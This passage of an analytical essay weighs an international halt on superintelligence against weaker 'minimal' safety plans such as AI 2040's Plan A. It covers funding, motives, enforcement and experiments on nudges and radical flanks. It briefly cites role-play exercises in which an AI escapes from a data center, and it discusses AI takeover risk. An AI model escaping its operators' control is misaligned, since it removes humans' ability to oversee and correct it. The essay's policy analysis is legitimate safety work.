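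The research ban is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They include it because better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough for anyone to train it without approval. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

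They call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risk of AI takeover. In their view, even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and nobody, including any regulator who might license superintelligence, knows how to align it. They concede that having AI systems do the alignment research might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

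A halt is risky too. Scher and colleagues worry about countries that don't join and secret projects in countries that do, and they say the effectiveness of enforcement is hard to predict. If the agreement had a 20 percent chance of failing, and failure led to a 50 percent chance of extinction (both numbers are invented), the total risk of extinction would be 10 percent, the level they reject. Racing could still be far worse, so the case for their agreement also depends on comparing its risk with that of the alternatives.

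### The case that the efforts are complementary

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* is a reply to Tegmark from someone who shares his pessimism about racing but dislikes his division of people into two camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone working on either plan can have little hope for the other and still be glad that people are trying it.

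The author thinks Plan 2 gets so much more money that a donor should probably give to Plan 1 even if they have more hope for Plan 2. As an invented example, suppose Plan 2 has $100 million, Plan 1 has $5 million, and doubling either budget does the same amount of good. Another $5 million would double Plan 1's budget but increase Plan 2's by only 5 percent, so it would do about 14 times as much good if given to Plan 1. The donor should choose Plan 2 only if they think doubling its budget would do more than about 14 times as much good as doubling Plan 1's.

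The author gives no figures for the actual budgets. They also leave much AI policy work out of Plan 1 because they think it hardly reduces extinction risk, so the size of the gap depends partly on what one counts. A campaign might achieve little until it is large enough to influence a government, so the first few million dollars could do less good than this calculation suggests. Still, one commenter agreed that people should allocate effort mainly by how neglected each plan is, and prepare for every major possibility.

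The author is more worried about motives than about money. They distinguish people who sincerely work on Plan 2 from status seekers who have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. The two groups often share workplaces and friends, so sincere researchers may become reluctant to support a halt without noticing why. The author feared that asking people which side they were on would push sincere researchers even closer to the status seekers.

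A commenter listed other motives that could lead people to prefer Plan 2, including wealth, the wish not to look weird to friends, a need to feel in control of events, and an inability to do nothing. But the commenter had also met people who seemed sincere and still disagreed after being carefully taken through the whole argument for a halt. Some doubted that AI would improve very suddenly. Others expected a long pause to become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy.

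Suspicion about motives is therefore a reasonable warning to oneself but a poor way to judge other people. The author treats reluctance to sign the superintelligence statement as a possible symptom of such motives, but accepts that people have several understandable reasons not to sign. The OpenAI employee who refused gave reasons that halt advocates can answer on their merits, and those reasons would be no better or worse if the employee cared a great deal about status.

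### What the efforts compete for

A campaign for a halt and a second-best plan can be compatible and still compete for money, since a grant for testing models can't also pay for a campaign. The person who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* for members of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement's money, power and influence was in the racing camp.

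People's time is limited too. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* was written by someone who had spent about three and a half years on alignment research before moving to Plan 1, so the research field lost a worker to the campaign. However, many researchers would make poor lobbyists, and many lobbyists couldn't do the research. The two efforts compete most for the few people who are good at both, such as well-known scientists who can explain the danger to a minister.

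Credibility is harder to divide between the campaign for a halt and second-best plans. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading AI company would have signed the superintelligence statement but feared the effect on his career. The OpenAI employee encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it, and knew of nobody there who had suffered for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Even if no company punishes anyone, a researcher who needs managers' trust to get precautions adopted has a reason not to say that they want the whole project to stop.

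One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* saw a more direct conflict, arguing that people who aren't trying to stop the race will want to go faster and win it if they think they care more about alignment than their rivals do. This is a fair criticism of a company that uses its safety plan as a reason to get ahead, but not of an outside researcher who tells every company how to monitor its models, since that advice doesn't favor any of them.

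Officials also have limited attention. A minister who has an hour for AI risk may leave with one recommendation, and requiring companies to follow a list of precautions is much easier than negotiating with China.

### How halt advocates received Plan A

Halt advocates do not always treat second-best plans as competitors. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, over Plan S, an immediate shutdown. Nate Soares of MIRI, who advocates a halt, did not oppose it.

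According to Mowshowitz, Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. Soares doubted that it would work as written, because he expects people doing alignment research with AI help to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that people would be unlikely to listen. An exceptionally competent and lucky humanity might still notice the warning signs during Plan A and switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance. Trying Plan A therefore "doesn't look completely fatal" to him.

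This depends on leaders changing course in time. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that in many of his group's role-playing exercises, presidents let the situation get out of hand, then suddenly decided to shut everything down, often after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data center. By then it was usually too late. Most of those exercises began with a race, so they may be weak evidence of how leaders who had already agreed to slow down would act. They still suggest that a plan should specify its warning signs beforehand.

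Kokotajlo fears that a shutdown wouldn't last, and he guesses that it would also be harder to win support for than Plan A. But Plan A might collapse too. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own analysis gives its agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If a halt broke down at the same rate, it would have only a 14 percent chance of lasting intact for 30 years, which supports Kokotajlo's preference for a plan that needs less time.

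In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic suggested that governments make the collapse of a halt agreement less dangerous by destroying many of the existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories, and the machines that supply them. The critic thought that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

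A representative of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make secret projects more dangerous. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have powerful AI too, but it might get far ahead in a world that had given up advanced chips. The critic answered that chips wear out after about five years and spies would probably discover the hidden project before then. Kokotajlo has also said that a shutdown would give up enormous benefits from AI at around human level.

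The critic also worried about Plan A because officials can count factories much more easily than they can judge algorithms. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a technique that seems only to make its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics then notice that the model has become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined out of concern about a data center that is harming fish, and by the time it acts, several other companies have probably copied the technique. The critic admits that AI assistants might help a regulator move faster, but a slowdown could still fail in this way without anyone openly breaking the agreement.

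Plan A and a halt would both require governments to find the world's chips and inspect data centers. But they conflict over research, because Scher and colleagues would ban much of the work that Plan A would make companies publish. Another reader of *AI 2040* argued that open publication is what drives progress in AI. Since nobody can take back a published algorithm, trying Plan A first might make a later halt harder to enforce.

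Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is feasible now but not what will be feasible in a few years, and that he might switch to something like Plan S if it turned out to be more realistic. The two leading figures on opposite sides thus saw their disagreement as being about politics and the difficulty of alignment, and each could imagine supporting the other's plan.

Soares's welcome for Plan A doesn't extend to minimal plans. Plan A begins with a temporary stop and could build the institutions a halt needs, whereas a company that follows a minimal plan may do neither. Plan A's relative moderation did not win over every opponent of pauses. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who dismissed it as one more proposal to pause and work out what to do. Larsen replied that Plan A would have developers reach the level of top human experts quickly and pause only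 then, but Tabarrok still saw it as a plan to buy time.

### Experiments on nudges and radicals

Research on climate policy gives halt advocates some of their best evidence that a weak measure can reduce support for a strong one. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, describes six experiments that they published in 2019. The strong measure was a carbon tax, and the weak one was a nudge that enrolled households in a renewable energy program by default. A nudge changes people's behavior without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive.

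Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide and an Inch Deep* (2019) reports that 70 percent of participants supported the tax before hearing of the nudge and 53 percent afterwards, though the tax itself had not changed. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without serious costs. One experiment involved people who work in policymaking, so the effect may not be limited to voters who know little about the subject.

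According to Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers also found that the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when participants learned how little the nudge would do, or that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Knowing that the nudge would do little didn't make people less willing to support it. If the same is true of AI, someone proposing a minimal plan can admit its limits without persuading companies to abandon it.

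Suppose a minimal plan reduced the chance of a treaty by the same proportion as the nudge reduced support for the tax, from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent. If the risk of catastrophe were 15 percent under the treaty and 50 percent under racing, the plan would still lower the total risk if it cut the risk under racing by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If the risk under racing were 80 percent, the cut would have to exceed about 1.7 points. A good minimal plan could easily achieve this, but a list of feasible precautions that hardly work might not. The calculation is only illustrative, because the chance that governments sign a treaty doesn't change in proportion to survey results.

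The experiments also differ from the AI case in three important ways. Participants considered two policies that the same government could adopt, whereas a company carries out a minimal plan and governments would have to impose a halt. A nudge also sounds pleasant, unlike a plan with a 20 percent chance of AI takeover. Finally, the correction that worked was about how little the nudge would achieve. A minimal plan might achieve a lot, say by halving the risk, and still leave a terrible risk, which is more complicated to explain.

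*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on the animal rights movement and one on the climate movement, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda did not have this effect. The radical tactics made the moderate group look less extreme by comparison, even though the researchers hadn't changed anything about it.

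If this carried over to AI, the campaign for a halt would help people who want milder regulation more than it would help bring about a halt, and defenders of minimal plans would have a selfish reason to welcome it. But halt advocates mostly have a radical agenda and ordinary tactics, such as petitions and posters, so the experiments give little reason to expect their campaign to help even the people who want milder regulation. The experiments certainly don't support using violence, which could discredit the campaign and would be wrong anyway.

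The two sets of experiments could both imply a disadvantage for a halt, because the milder option benefits from the comparison in each. But a halt that keeps existing AI running looks moderate next to a proposal to destroy the world's chip factories. People may also compare Plan A with racing and find the plan drastic, as Tabarrok did. How a minimal plan affects support for a halt could therefore depend on which other options the reader has heard about.

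### Writing a plan that leaves room for a halt

The easiest safeguard is to state the remaining risk at the beginning, define the event, and give the conditions that the estimate assumes. Shlegeris's preface is a good model because it includes both a figure and his judgment that the risk is unacceptable. The carbon tax experiments suggest that such candor can protect support for a stronger measure, although nobody has tested this on AI plans. Most people will hear only a short summary, so the risk should be in the title or the first sentence.

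The plan should also say when the company must stop, who decides, and what happens next. Scher and colleagues argue that developers need to stop before they train a dangerous system, because once the system exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as who trains new ones. A company that waits for clear proof of danger may wait too long, since it can end up in Karnofsky's grey zone, where it can prove neither danger nor safety. A better plan would make the company stop by default unless its safety team makes a convincing case for continuing by a fixed date.

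Building AI of roughly human ability for safety research, as most minimal plans propose, could make a later halt harder. A plan can reduce this problem by requiring the company to protect its models from theft, keep an inventory of its chips that inspectors could check, and avoid publishing methods that make dangerous AI cheaper to train. These steps would help governments enforce a halt even if the company never supported one.

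An author who favors a halt should say so in the plan itself and explain what would make them prefer it to the precautions they recommend. They should also describe its costs fairly. Many readers may imagine that a halt means switching off every AI system, but Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current ones. An author who thinks a halt would do more harm than good should say that instead, because insincere support would mislead officials too.

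A company that won't stop alone could promise to stop if its main rivals accepted the same terms and inspectors could verify that they had. Tegmark similarly invited employees who were afraid to sign the superintelligence statement to tell him they would sign if a certain number of colleagues did. A company's promise would constrain it little while its rivals refused, so it wouldn't prove good faith. But a government trying to arrange a halt would at least know which companies had already agreed to one, and on what terms.
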